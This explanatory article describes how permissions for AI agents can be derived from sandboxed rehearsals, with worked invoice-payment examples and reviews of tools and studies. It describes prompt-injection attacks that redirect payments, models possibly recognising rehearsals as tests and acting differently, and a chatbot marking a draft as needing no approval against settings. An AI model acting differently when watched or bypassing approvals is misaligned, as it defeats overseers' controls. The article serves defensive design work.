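# Letting an AI agent's rehearsal decide what it is permitted to do

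## What does it mean to let a rehearsal decide an agent's permissions?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a mailbox or a payment service. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide what it may do with those tools. One way is to run the agent on the task first in an environment that should have no lasting outside effects, record everything it uses there, and permit only that when it does the task for real. The trial run is called a rehearsal, or dry run.

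### Agents, permissions and least privilege

To call a tool, the model writes a request that names the tool and gives the details, for instance "send email" with an address and a text. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before it picks the next call, so nobody has a full list of the calls beforehand. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, attribute much of the difficulty of authorising agents to this. The user states a goal, the agent chooses the operations as it gathers information, and two routes to the same goal may use quite different resources.

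A permission is one specific thing the agent may do, such as reading a particular folder. A grant is the whole set of permissions it holds for a task. Zhou and Zhang treat the grant as part of the user's authority, lent to the agent under conditions. Rehearsals usually take place in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach while it runs. Phone owners know permissions from apps that need consent to use certain features or data. Agents have fewer such controls so far. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, an agent system with just four coarse permissions for its sandboxed tools.

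The usual standard for granting permissions is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define it as the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. With agents, there is also a risk that someone will trick the model into misusing its permissions. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that is allowed to read local files and send email so that it can send out meeting summaries. An attacker who hides instructions in a document the assistant reads (a prompt injection) can use these permissions to have private files emailed elsewhere.

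Two more of the eight principles matter here, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation. Under fail-safe defaults, the system denies all access except what it explicitly permits. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access and may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object.

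*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that practice has rarely matched the principle of least privilege. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies fell short with human staff because no one could reissue an employee's permissions for every task, so they attached permissions to roles instead. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software can also work out a set of permissions when the task is assigned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. Developers then need a way to find the smallest set of permissions a given task requires, and rehearsal is one such way.

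### The scheme in four steps

1. The agent rehearses the task in a sandbox, or against copies of the real files and stand-ins for the real services.
2. Software around the agent records the tool calls, files, network connections and other resources that the run used. This record is the trace.
3. A generalisation rule turns the particular actions in the trace into the wider class of actions that the grant will allow. An approver, who may be a person or an automated system, looks at a preview (an account of the rehearsal) and accepts or refuses.
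4. In the real run, software outside the model checks each action against the grant and blocks whatever the grant does not cover.

Suppose a small firm asks an accounting agent to pay November's supplier invoices. For the rehearsal the firm gives it copies of the invoice folder and the ledger, a test version of the payment service that accepts orders without moving money, and a mail server that stores messages instead of delivering them. The agent lists the folder, opens the twelve invoices in it, reads the ledger for the suppliers' bank details, creates twelve payments and emails each supplier that the money is on its way. That makes 38 tool calls. The trace, and a reasonable grant drawn from it, might look like this:

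| Trace of the rehearsal | Grant for the real run |
|---|---|
| Listed the folder "invoices/november" and read 12 files in it | Read any file in "invoices/november" |
| Read the ledger once | Read the ledger, without changing it |
| Created 12 payments to 12 bank accounts, the largest for £4,180 | Create payments to those 12 accounts, up to £5,000 each |
| Sent 12 emails to 12 supplier addresses | Send email to those 12 addresses |

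Everything else stays forbidden, including editing the ledger, paying a new account and reading the firm's inbox. If an invoice that arrives after the rehearsal contains a hidden instruction to pay another account, the payment fails even if the model follows the instruction.

The right-hand column already contains some judgement, because the trace alone doesn't justify turning twelve file names into a whole folder or £4,180 into £5,000. If the rule had widened twelve addresses to "any address", the result would have been an over-grant, which allows more than the task needs. An under-grant lacks something the task needs. For example, if a thirteenth supplier sends an invoice between the rehearsal and the real run, the agent can read it but cannot pay it. The firm can also set a ceiling, a limit independent of the rehearsal that no grant may exceed, such as £10,000 for any single payment. Amazon's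 cloud business, AWS, recommends the same combination in *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, which tells customers to generate an agent's policy from its logged activity and to put a fixed maximum above it.

A grant can lose its limits on the way to the service that has to enforce them. Zhou and Zhang give the case of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential and would deliver to anybody. In the invoice example, the limit to twelve addresses works only if something between the agent and the mail server checks each recipient. Commercial products have shown a similar gap. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) includes a logged request from the Claude chatbot that marked an email draft as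 needing no approval, although the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval".

### Learning modes in operating systems

Operating-system security tools have derived permissions from observed behaviour for more than twenty years. Many of them monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) presented Systrace, which can build a policy during a training run. Whenever the program makes a system call that the policy doesn't yet cover, Systrace adds a line permitting it. In later runs, Systrace prompts the user about any call outside the policy or, once the user has finalised the policy, automatically refuses the call and logs it. Provos had to edit policies by hand for programs that generate random file names.

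AppArmor, a Linux tool, has a learning or "complain" mode that lets a program overstep its profile and only logs the breach. In *Building profiles from the command line*, a guide from the Linux distributor SUSE, the administrator starts the profiling tool, exercises as many of the program's functions as possible, answers questions about the logged accesses, and then switches the profile to enforcement. For a long-running server, exercising the program's functions can take days or weeks.

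For SELinux, another Linux access-control system, the tool audit2allow reads the log of operations that the system denied and writes rules that might have let them succeed. The tool's manual page, *audit2allow* (Srivastava and Walsh, 2010), warns administrators against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" the tool recommends.

The method has since spread to cloud accounts and agents. AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* describes a service that drafts a policy from the recorded activity of a user or role. Greywall, a small open-source sandbox for coding agents, also has a learning mode. According to a developer's review, wshoffner.dev's *The Blackwall Between Your AI Agent and Your Filesystem*, it traces what the agent accesses and generates a least-privilege profile from the trace.

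### Written rules and prompts before each action

Somebody could instead write the policy by hand. A handwritten policy has the advantage of not depending on what the agent happened to do on one occasion, but it takes labour to write, and the writer must foresee every legitimate input. Abaev and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends trips, whose policy would have to list every possible destination and landmark. Broader rules are easier to write. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without a software background set rules about everyday consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. But a rule at that level ("the agent may spend money on invoices") permits much more than the grant in the table.

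A language model can also draft the policy from the task description, before anything runs. This saves labour, but the results are mixed. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that on AuthBench, which tests this skill, frontier models could both withhold access that a task needed and grant access it did not need.

The other main alternative is for the agent to propose each call and wait for a person to approve or reject it. The person at least sees the real action with its real details, but in the invoice example they would face 38 prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses approval fatigue and cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of such requests. The paper also describes a problem that affects automated approvers too, which is that the text of a command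 may not reveal what the command does. Its example is "make clean && make", which asks a build tool to clear out old files and rebuild the program. In one project the command deletes only files that the build can regenerate, but in another, where a configuration file defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code and the project's history.

Running the command in a sandbox would expose the difference, and this is the best argument for any form of rehearsal. The firm can observe what a task touches instead of guessing, and it has one decision to make instead of 38. But the firm has to build and maintain the test payment service, and the agent does the work twice.

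### Three forms of rehearsal

The invoice scheme uses one rehearsal per task. The agent rehearses this month's job, the firm approves a grant for that job, and the grant ends when the job does. This should give the narrowest permissions, but it also depends the most on a single run.

With a learning period, the firm would instead let the agent handle many different jobs in a staging system, derive a single policy from all the traces, and apply it from then on. Systrace and AppArmor use a learning period, as does the system of Abaev and colleagues. They tested theirs on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. They built each policy from 60 staging runs, then tested it on 40 ordinary inputs and 10 violating ones.

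In trial execution, each rehearsal covers a single action. The system runs each command in a reversible environment, inspects the effects, and then keeps or discards them. The agent gets no standing permission for the whole task. Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, takes a snapshot, runs the command once, reports its effects to a language model for approval, and restores the snapshot if the model rejects them. *Tether* (2026) stages each command's effects in a similar way and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. In *Cordon* (2026), the agent's file changes go to a shadow copy. The agent can read them back as though they were real, but they are not visible outside until the system commits them.

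Published experiments mostly test the learning period and trial execution. The closest to a test of one rehearsal per task is *Aletheia* (2026), which has a coding agent do the same task twice from the same starting point, once with all the permissions its instructions request and once with one of them removed, and runs the same tests on both results. This checks whether the removed permission was necessary, but it does not derive a grant from one run and then restrict a second, real run to that grant. One rehearsal per task sounds like the most natural form and in theory gives the tightest grants, but the evidence on it therefore has to come largely from experiments on related forms.

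### Four assumptions

Whichever form it takes, the scheme only works if certain things are true of the rehearsal and of the people around it.

The first is coverage, which means the rehearsal has to exercise what the real run will need. Provos said that a training run which misses some of a program's paths cannot produce a good policy by itself. He also assumed that the program contained no malicious code and handled only harmless data during training, since otherwise the policy might permit undesirable actions. The invoices used in the rehearsal have to be harmless too. If the one with the hidden instruction was already in the folder, and the agent obeyed it, the attacker's bank account is in the trace and may well end up in the grant.

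A rehearsal environment has fidelity if its copies and stand-ins respond as the real systems would, at least wherever the response affects what the agent does next or what its actions cause. There is a fidelity gap if, for example, a test payment service accepts every order immediately but the real bank holds large ones for a second signature.

The agent must also act in the real run as it did in rehearsal, given the same circumstances. Systrace's users had little reason to wonder whether a name server could tell a training run from normal operation. But language models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test or a simulation, whether or not they say so. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

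The last assumption is that the person or automated system approving the grant can tell from the preview whether it is suitable. The firm's finance manager, for example, has to look at twelve bank accounts and a spending limit and know whether the ninth account belongs to the company that supplies the paper.

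## How is the record of a rehearsal turned into permissions?

A trace lists what the agent did in one or more rehearsals. A grant must determine whether each call the agent might make in the real run is allowed, including calls that aren't in the trace. The trace could serve as the policy only if the real run repeated the rehearsal exactly, which rarely happens with language models. The generalisation rule determines which calls outside the trace are allowed, so two firms with identical traces but different rules can end up with very different grants.

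### One payment, three grants

Suppose one of the twelve suppliers in the invoice example is Acme, which bills in euros. The trace contains one payment to Acme's bank account, for 1,240 euros with the reference "Acme invoice 2207". Here are three grants somebody could derive from that line.

| Grant | What it permits | A legitimate payment it blocks | A harmful payment it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
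| Literal | 1,240 euros to Acme's account with the reference "Acme invoice 2207" | A corrected invoice for 1,190 euros | The same payment ten times over |
| Pattern-based | Any amount to any payee whose name begins with "Acme" | December's invoice, after Acme renames itself Apex | 90,000 euros to an attacker's account in the name "Acme Services" |
| Range-based | Up to 2,000 euros to Acme's account | A larger order, for 2,600 euros | A padded invoice for 1,900 euros |

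The literal grant is fragile, although it looks the safest. The model may word the reference slightly differently the second time ("Invoice 2207, Acme"), and then the software refuses a payment that everyone wanted. The grant also doesn't prevent repeated payments, because each of the ten matches the recorded one. To prevent them, the grant needs a limit on the number of payments, and the software has to track what the agent has already paid.

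The pattern-based grant works better for new invoices and new wording. But whoever writes the pattern decides which parts of the text matter, and an attacker can choose a name that matches it. A range based on a single observation runs from 1,240 to 1,240, which is the same as the literal grant. The 2,000 in the table comes from somebody's idea of what Acme usually charges, which is not in the trace.

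It makes more sense to give each detail of the call its own rule, for example requiring the exact account number, allowing a range for the amount and setting no condition on the reference. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) does something similar. It lists recorded values only for details drawn from a small or slowly changing pool, such as recipients, accounts and file references. It leaves out message texts and web addresses, which change on nearly every call.

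The list is the second of three checks. The first is a classifier that examines the order of the agent's actions and the source of each value. If that is inconclusive, the system consults the list. If a value is new and the system cannot verify its source, a language model compares the call with the user's request. Sequeira and Iqbal give the example of a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, which contains an account number the system has never seen. The user did ask for the payment, but a list of past values cannot determine whether to allow it.

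On a large set of recorded runs, the system let through 96.4% of the benign ones and stopped 96.8% of the attacks. The classifier decided 96.1% of actions, the language model 3.1%, and the list only 0.8%. The classifier had far more data to learn from than a rehearsal would provide, since the dataset holds 5,380 runs, of which 2,081 are successful attacks. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that the last check won't reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in its account number.

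### Tool calls, network connections and system calls

What the record of the Acme payment contains depends on where the software captures it. A record of tool calls includes the payee and the amount. A network record shows an encrypted connection to the payment service, and a system-call record shows that a program opened a connection and wrote a few hundred bytes to it. A permission derived from the network or system-call record would let the agent pay anyone, including an attacker, because neither record identifies the payee.

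For payments, this more or less settles the matter in favour of tool calls, but it doesn't for very general tools such as the shell. If the agent writes a script and runs it through the shell, the tool-call record shows one command, even though the script may delete files or contact servers. *ActPlane* (2026) includes such cases in its tests and enforces its rules in the operating system, where the script's actions are visible. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that confinement covers routes that a check on tool calls may miss, but that its precision depends on how well the policy's restrictions translate into requests, processes and objects.

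Existing tools record at different levels of detail. The learning mode of GreyhavenHQ's *greywall* works at the level of files. The sandbox described in agentsh's *Features* can watch one program's network connections for a set period, such as an hour, and write what it finds to a rules file. It also supports finer, handwritten rules about web requests, such as one that lets an agent read a code repository and manage its issues but do nothing else there. For a payment service, such a rule could distinguish viewing payments from creating them. But the rule covers only the type of request and the address, so it couldn't limit the payee or the amount if those details are in the body of the request, as they usually are.

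In *Runtime-Derived Least Privilege for AI Agents*, Ben Naim (2026) recommends setting rules at several levels at once. He warns that a tight list of system calls soon breaks for agents that write their own code, because each new piece of code makes different calls. Ben Naim works for ARMO, which sells a product for this, and offers no measurements. The warning is still plausible, so the oldest form of learned policy, the kind Systrace produced, probably suits coding agents worst.

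### Actions seen only once

An action that appears once in the trace may be an ordinary part of the job, a mistake, or the start of an attack. Ben Naim suggests that, for a stable agent observed over fourteen days, the policy should permit only actions that occurred more than five times across more than three sessions, and a person should review anything rarer. Abaev and colleagues also mention using a minimum frequency or a manual check to keep odd inputs out of a policy.

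A threshold of this sort needs a learning period. If the agent rehearses each task only once, it pays Acme and the other eleven suppliers once each, and the threshold would remove all twelve payments. A scheme with one rehearsal per task therefore has to accept actions seen only once, which leaves the approver and the ceiling as the only protection against a bad one. Even with a learning period, the threshold also removes actions the agent needs only once a year.

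Older research on mining access rules from logs had a related problem. According to *VEPA* (2026), which reviews some of that research, overly permissive rules are a central concern where evidence is sparse. A program that looks for a compact general rule can easily choose one that is far too general when it has few examples.

### How AgentGuardian builds its rules

AgentGuardian, a system by Abaev and colleagues, generalises in several ways at once. During the staging phase, users give the agent ordinary tasks while the system logs the prompts, the model's written reasoning and the tool calls. The method relies on nobody misusing the agent in this period. The system then produces a separate policy for each tool in each agent role, which keeps a research agent's permission to read office documents separate from an IT agent's permission to read system files.

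The first part of the policy is a graph of permitted tool sequences. The system draws an arrow from tool A to tool B only if B came directly after A in at least one staging run. For example, one of the agents lists the files in a folder, reads some of them, searches the internet and then creates a directory. It would violate the policy if a hidden instruction made it search the internet before it had read anything. The graph generalises a little beyond the staging runs. Where those runs contained repeated reads, the printed policy marks the tool as repeatable and gives no maximum, so the agent may make any number of reads even if it made only a handful in staging.

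Next, the system groups similar calls to the same tool. It turns each call into a list of 150 numbers: 64 represent the tool's input, 32 the model's reasoning, 32 the result and 16 the type of tool. The last six are measurements: the maximum numbers of input and output tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), the earliest and latest hour, the longest idle time and the longest processing time. Calls with similar lists form a cluster. For an AI travel agent, "New York", "Washington" and "Chicago" might start as three clusters and then merge into one for American cities.

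Each cluster gets its own rule. For the measurements this is a range based on the values seen. For text, the system looks for shared beginnings and endings and turns them into regular expressions, which are formulas that describe a set of strings. "Invoice" followed by any four digits would be one. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then condenses the draft expressions into a smaller set. The final policy for a tool T joins everything up:

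allow(T, x, a) = path(T) ∧ [R₁(x, a) ∨ R₂(x, a) ∨ … ∨ R_K(x, a)]

R_k(x, a) = text_k(x) ∧ attributes_k(a)

Here x is the input text, a stands for the measurements, and K is the number of clusters; ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". In words, the agent may make the call if the preceding tools follow a permitted path and at least one cluster accepts both the text and the measurements.

Suppose the payment tool has two clusters, one for supplier invoices, which the agent pays in the afternoon, and one for the rent, which it pays at three in the morning. A payment to Acme, a supplier, at three in the morning fails because a call must match the same cluster in both time and text. This one has the wrong time for the invoice cluster and the wrong text for the rent cluster.

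The amount is poorly controlled. AgentGuardian's ranges cover only tokens and times, so the 1,240 euros would presumably count as part of the input text. A text pattern that accepts any four digits would also accept 9,999, so anyone who wanted a spending limit would have to add it separately.

### A file rule that allows too much

Abaev and colleagues print one complete policy, for the tool with which their research agent reads files. The rule for file paths is this regular expression:

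`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The vertical bars separate three alternatives, and `[^\s]*` matches any run of characters without a space. According to the caption, the rule limits the agent to text files in the folders "Cars" and "AI", and within "AI" to names that start with "ai" and end with "-2025". The first two alternatives do that, but the third names no folder. Because a slash is not a space, the third accepts `./Payroll/salaries.txt` and even `./../../passwords.txt`, which is outside the agent's own folder. It also matches every path that the first two match, so they are redundant.

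The rule still excludes other file types, paths that start from the top of the disk, and names with spaces, but within those limits it grants far too much. The cause isn't known. Perhaps the staging runs included a text file outside both folders, and the software kept the "./" at the start and the ".txt" at the end and allowed anything without spaces between them. If the file was directly in the agent's main folder, `[^\s/]*` would have been enough, since the one extra character also excludes slashes. Because "or" joins the alternatives, a path that matches the loosest one is allowed even if it matches none of the others.

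### Why more runs can make a rule tighter

If a grant consisted of everything observed in rehearsal, more runs could add payees or folders but never remove any. A single range likewise never shrinks, because each new value either falls inside it or widens it.

Abaev and colleagues found the reverse for the tool that writes files. The patterns they derived from 10 samples accepted any text, while those from all 60 were much more restrictive. The paper describes this as in line with its principle of "tightening the belt", but doesn't test which step is responsible. Clustering seems the most likely cause. The payment references "Acme invoice 2207", "November rent" and "Deposit for van", for example, have no beginning or ending in common, so the only single pattern that covers all three accepts everything. Sixty references might include thirty invoices, a dozen rents and several deposits. The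 software could then put each kind in its own cluster and find a narrow pattern for it, and the three narrow patterns together would accept far less than a single pattern covering everything. The language model that condenses the patterns may also do better with more examples.

This is a problem for patterns derived from a single rehearsal. One run of the invoice job makes twelve payments of the same kind, which might be enough to derive a pattern for supplier references. But it reads the ledger only once, and no program can tell from one example which part of a file name is fixed and which part will change next month. In that case, a literal rule with a few margins chosen by a person is probably better. Learned patterns suit an agent that does many similar jobs over a long period.

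More samples don't solve every problem. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that patterns for free text cannot reliably separate ordinary requests from malicious instructions, because an instruction to leak a file can look much like any other sentence.

### How well the learned policy worked

Abaev and colleagues got these results from the test on two applications described earlier:

| | Research assistant | IT support | Both |
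|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Benign runs wrongly rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Benign runs that failed through model error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

Twenty violations are too few for a firm estimate of the miss rate. With 2 misses, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Some of the misleading inputs were also easy to spot. The published examples for the research assistant include the malformed email address "gracewilson@@mail", which a simple validity check would catch without any learning, and a request for a summary covering 2028. The examples for the IT agent are more realistic. In one, a complaint about a slow computer ends with an order to list every user on the company's network.

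Half of the wrongful rejections involved very long inputs or processing times, up to five and ten times the expected values respectively. The rest came from tool sequences that had not occurred in staging. None came from the text patterns. That sounds like a success for the patterns, but if others were as loose as the one for file paths, they had little chance of rejecting anything. Abaev and colleagues had also softened the numeric limits for the test, and counted a breach only when a value was more than double the learned one. (The permitted hours of the day stayed strict.)

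The policy also stopped the six runs in the last row, in which the agent's model, GPT-4.1, had invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. Abaev and colleagues reasonably don't count these as wrongful rejections, since the agent was doing the wrong thing. But in 14 of 80 runs (17.5%), a user with a legitimate request didn't get the result.

When they switched to a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, such model errors rose from 4 to 24 for the research assistant and from 2 to 13 for IT support. They also report that a weak model's mistakes get into the staging traces and produce worse policies. So the quality of the permissions depends partly on the agent's competence.

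### Recording tools and cloud logs

Commercial and open-source tools mostly generalise more crudely. AgentPerms, a small open-source program, records an agent's tool calls during normal use and writes a policy from them. It puts every tool the agent used on a list of allowed tools, and reduces the folders the agent touched to the smallest set that covers them. It then adds fixed lists of actions that it forbids or that need a person's approval, such as running shell commands, deleting code repositories and sending email. It can also lock the tools by storing each one's name, description and input format and giving a warning if any of these later changes. This is a sensible precaution, because a permission may allow something different once the tool it covers has changed.

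The policy format has fields for tools and file paths, but none for other details of a call. This is a serious gap in the Acme case, because the recorded payment adds "create payment" to the list of allowed tools. The agent may then pay any sum to any account, unless somebody has put that tool on the approval list.

AgentPerms comes with a demonstration in which a policy stops all eight attacks, including the theft of a private key and the deletion of a database table. This is little evidence of how well the recording works, because the demonstration uses an example policy supplied with the program. The attacks also closely match that policy's fixed lists, and a call sent to a person for approval counts as blocked.

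The AWS service mentioned earlier does something similar with cloud activity logs. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, it reviews up to 90 days of logs and drafts a policy containing the actions the account used. Where AWS can restrict an action to particular resources, the draft has a placeholder, and the administrator fills in which storage folder or database the permission applies to. For Acme, the equivalent draft would be "create payments to ____".

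The logs also have gaps. The draft does not list individual actions on stored data, so an agent that reads invoices from cloud storage would lack permission to read them. It also omits the permission to hand a role to another service, because the log does not track it. But the analysis includes attempts that AWS denied, so the draft may contain actions the account was never able to carry out. An administrator who accepted the draft without reading it could withhold permissions the agent needs while granting some it should not have.

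AWS notes that many customers use the service for something close to a rehearsal. They give test accounts very broad permissions, have them carry out a specific set of tasks for a short time, and generate a policy from the result. AWS tells them to review and edit the policy, but its own example of an edited policy still permits every action on two large services, for all resources, which falls well short of least privilege. In *Automated Systrace Policy Creation*, O'Reilly was also cautious about Systrace's learned policies, recommending them as a starting point for narrowing access.

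### Permissions from source code, without a run

For ordinary programs, a tool can work out the permissions by reading the code instead of observing a run. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for programs on AWS. It searches the source code for calls to AWS services, looks up which permissions each call needs, and adds permissions for calls that one service makes to another. When a program uploads a file to encrypted storage, for example, the storage service requests a key from a second service, and the program needs permission for that too, even though its code doesn't refer to keys. The tool then writes the policy, with a note showing which line of code or chain of calls between services each permission comes from.

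Filieri and colleagues tested the tool on ten small test programs, each written in four languages. Its policies were sufficient for nine. The tenth failed because the tool's table of behind-the-scenes calls lacked an entry, which they have since added. On a larger chatbot application, the policies were sufficient for 11 of 12 components. The other failed because it made some of its AWS calls through a helper library, whose code the tool does not analyse.

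The policies from Filieri and colleagues' tool allow some actions that the programs don't need. For the small programs, the researchers worked out a minimal policy, from which they could remove nothing without breaking the program. The tool's policies contained 2.2 to 4.4 times as many actions as the minimal one, depending on the language. AWS's ready-made policies, even in the best possible selection, contained 51 times as many. For the chatbot, the developers' own policies listed on average 1.6 times as many actions as the tool's. That makes the tool's policies about 38% smaller, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 60%.

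Code analysis tends to permit too much, while observation tends to permit too little. The code contains every route through the program, including those that a given run never takes. For two of the chatbot's components, the tool listed 60 actions where the developers had listed 22 and 23, because it counted shared code that those components never used when running. The code also often lacks the names of folders and databases, which the program gets only when it runs, so the tool uses wildcards that match anything. A trace includes these names but omits the routes that the run didn't take. Filieri and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a policy based on the code and using the access logs to trim it after deployment.

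Code analysis can show which cloud permissions an agent's payment tool needs to work at all, and a firm could use those as an upper limit on what it grants. Whether November's work involves paying Acme can't be established from the code, because the model makes that choice during the run, after reading the invoice.

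## How many rehearsals does it take to see what the agent will need?

A permission the agent needs every time will appear in the trace of the first rehearsal. Permissions it needs only occasionally are harder to find, and how many rehearsals that takes depends mainly on how rarely it needs them.

### The chance of missing a rare need

Suppose the agent needs a certain permission in a fraction p of its runs. One rehearsal misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent rehearsals all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

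In the invoice example, a supplier sometimes sends a credit note, a document that reduces what the firm owes, for instance because of faulty goods. The agent has to enter the credit in the ledger, but the grant only lets it read the ledger. If 5% of the monthly jobs include a credit note, the need to edit the ledger has a 95% chance of not appearing in one rehearsal, and about a 4.6% chance of not appearing in any of 60. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

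| Share of runs with the need | Missed by 1 rehearsal | Missed by 10 | Missed by 60 | Missed by 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 4.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 55% | 4.9% |

A missed need only causes trouble if it comes up in the real run. With a single rehearsal, the chance that the credit note doesn't come up in rehearsal but does in the real run is 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 5%, which many firms would accept. But a job can have many rare needs. If it has ten independent ones, each with a 5% chance of arising in any run, there is a 39% chance that at least one comes up in the real run after the rehearsal missed it. With 60 rehearsals, this falls to about 2%.

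By the rule of three, if something has not happened in n independent runs, its true rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (This comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about −3.) A firm could apply this to a finished grant by running 60 fresh rehearsals under it. If the grant blocks nothing the agent needs in any of them, at most about 5% of similar runs should hit a missing permission. To lower that limit to 1%, the firm would need 300 such rehearsals.

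The Good-Turing estimate gives roughly the number of new permissions to expect in the next run. The firm counts the permissions that appeared in exactly one rehearsal and divides by the number of rehearsals. If 6 permissions each appeared in only one of 20 rehearsals, the estimate is 6/20, or 0.3 new permissions per run.

The estimate is useless after a single rehearsal, because one run contains no information about how much it missed. The original invoice run used 26 permissions (one folder, one ledger, twelve accounts and twelve addresses). Each appeared in exactly one rehearsal, so the estimate is that the next run will use 26 new ones, which is implausible.

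### Sixty rehearsals of the same month

All of this assumes that the rehearsals are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If the firm rehearses the November job sixty times, the agent's choices may vary, but it reads the same folder each time. If that folder has no credit note, none of the sixty rehearsals will show what the agent needs to handle one, whatever the formula gives. To vary the documents too, the firm would have to rehearse different months, and sixty of those would require five years of records.

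One rehearsal per task works better here than the formula suggests, because the agent rehearses with the documents it will use in the real run. If November has a credit note, it is probably already in the folder. The rehearsal can still miss something the agent will need if documents arrive late or the agent takes a different route in the real run.

Some needs never come up in rehearsal, no matter how many runs there are. For example, the test payment service may lack a step that the real bank requires.

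### Sandbox mining

Researchers have tested automated rehearsals on ordinary software. In sandbox mining, a test program tries out an application, records which sensitive functions the application uses, and sets up a sandbox that blocks the others. *Mining Sandboxes* (Jamrozik, 2018) describes Boxmate, a system for Android apps that Jamrozik and two colleagues first presented in 2016. Its test generator presses buttons at random, favouring those it has pressed least, and logs calls to 97 functions that access things like the camera, contacts and location.

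Jamrozik ran the test generator on 13 popular apps for at least two hours each. New calls soon stopped appearing. The generator found 11 distinct sensitive calls in Snapchat within ten minutes, and for ten of the other twelve apps the count levelled off within an hour. Jamrozik then scripted 18 typical uses, such as searching eBay or sending a snap, and checked them against the mined policies. Only two would have needed the user's confirmation. The eBay search required a login the generator did not have, and a photo editor opened a picture on the memory card that the tests had not found.

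Boxmate also has a stricter policy that ties each call to the button that triggers it. Snapchat can then read the contacts only when the user looks for friends. Under this policy the 18 uses needed 8 confirmations instead of 2, and Snapchat took over an hour to level off. A narrower grant needs more rehearsals because there are more separate things to observe. A grant that lists individual bank accounts should likewise need more rehearsals than one that permits payments in general.

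A levelled-off count is not enough reason to stop testing because, as Jamrozik acknowledges, it may only mean that the test generator has reached its limits. The count for eBay levelled off even though the tests never got past the login page. In a later trial, the generator got stuck in an app called Talking Angela, where it kept pressing items hidden behind a pop-up because it didn't recognise the "OK" button.

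Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, applied the method to containers, which are packages that run software separately from the rest of the machine. They ran test suites on eight popular containers, mostly databases and web servers, and recorded the system calls. No new calls appeared after the first two minutes. The mined profiles allowed 66 to 105 system calls, while the default profile of Docker, the container software they used, allowed more than 300. None of the 30 use cases they tried afterwards triggered a false alarm.

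Although none of the 30 use cases caused a false alarm, the rule of three means the true rate of false alarms could still be around 10%, even if the use cases were a random sample of real use. The sample wasn't random, because Wan and colleagues chose the use cases from the containers' documentation, and all nine for the Redis database were commands that the mining tests had already run.

They also decided against mining a profile for plain Python, because a programming language can potentially make any system call and the profile would be too coarse to be useful. Instead, they tested Python with a web framework installed. In this respect, an agent with a shell is more like plain Python than like a database.

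### Mined sandboxes as malware detectors

Later Android studies used mined sandboxes to detect malicious code added to apps. Bao, Le and Lo (2018), in *Mining sandboxes*, collected 102 pairs of apps, each an original and a copy with malicious code added. They ran test generators on the original for one minute, then checked whether the copy made any sensitive call that the original had not made. With five generators combined, they detected 77 of the 102 malicious copies.

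Some of the detection was due to code analysis by the tool that prepared the apps for logging. Da Costa, Medeiros and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring the Use of Static and Dynamic Analysis to Improve the Performance* that this analysis alone detected 43.75% of the malware.

In *Scaling Up*, the largest re-examination so far, Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) used 4,076 pairs. They ran the earlier study's best-performing generator on each app three times, for three minutes each time. They counted a copy as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. Of the copies the mined sandboxes flagged, 84% were malware, but the sandboxes found only 40% of all malware. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.54, compared with 0.90 on the old set of 102 pairs.

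One malware family, gappusin, explains much of the drop. The sandboxes missed 1,170 of its 1,337 samples. Handrick and colleagues analyzed 30 of them and found that the attackers had typically changed existing code so that the app downloaded a different data file. This required no new sensitive call, so the sandboxes had nothing to detect. Restricting an agent's permissions has the same weakness if an attacker can do the damage with permissions the agent already holds.

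These studies measured malware detection, and none of them tested whether an app could still do its job inside the sandbox. If the tests of the original app miss many of its calls, more of the copy's calls look new, so the sandbox flags more malware but can also block calls the app needs. Bao and colleagues treated every copy as malicious, so nothing could count as a false alarm.

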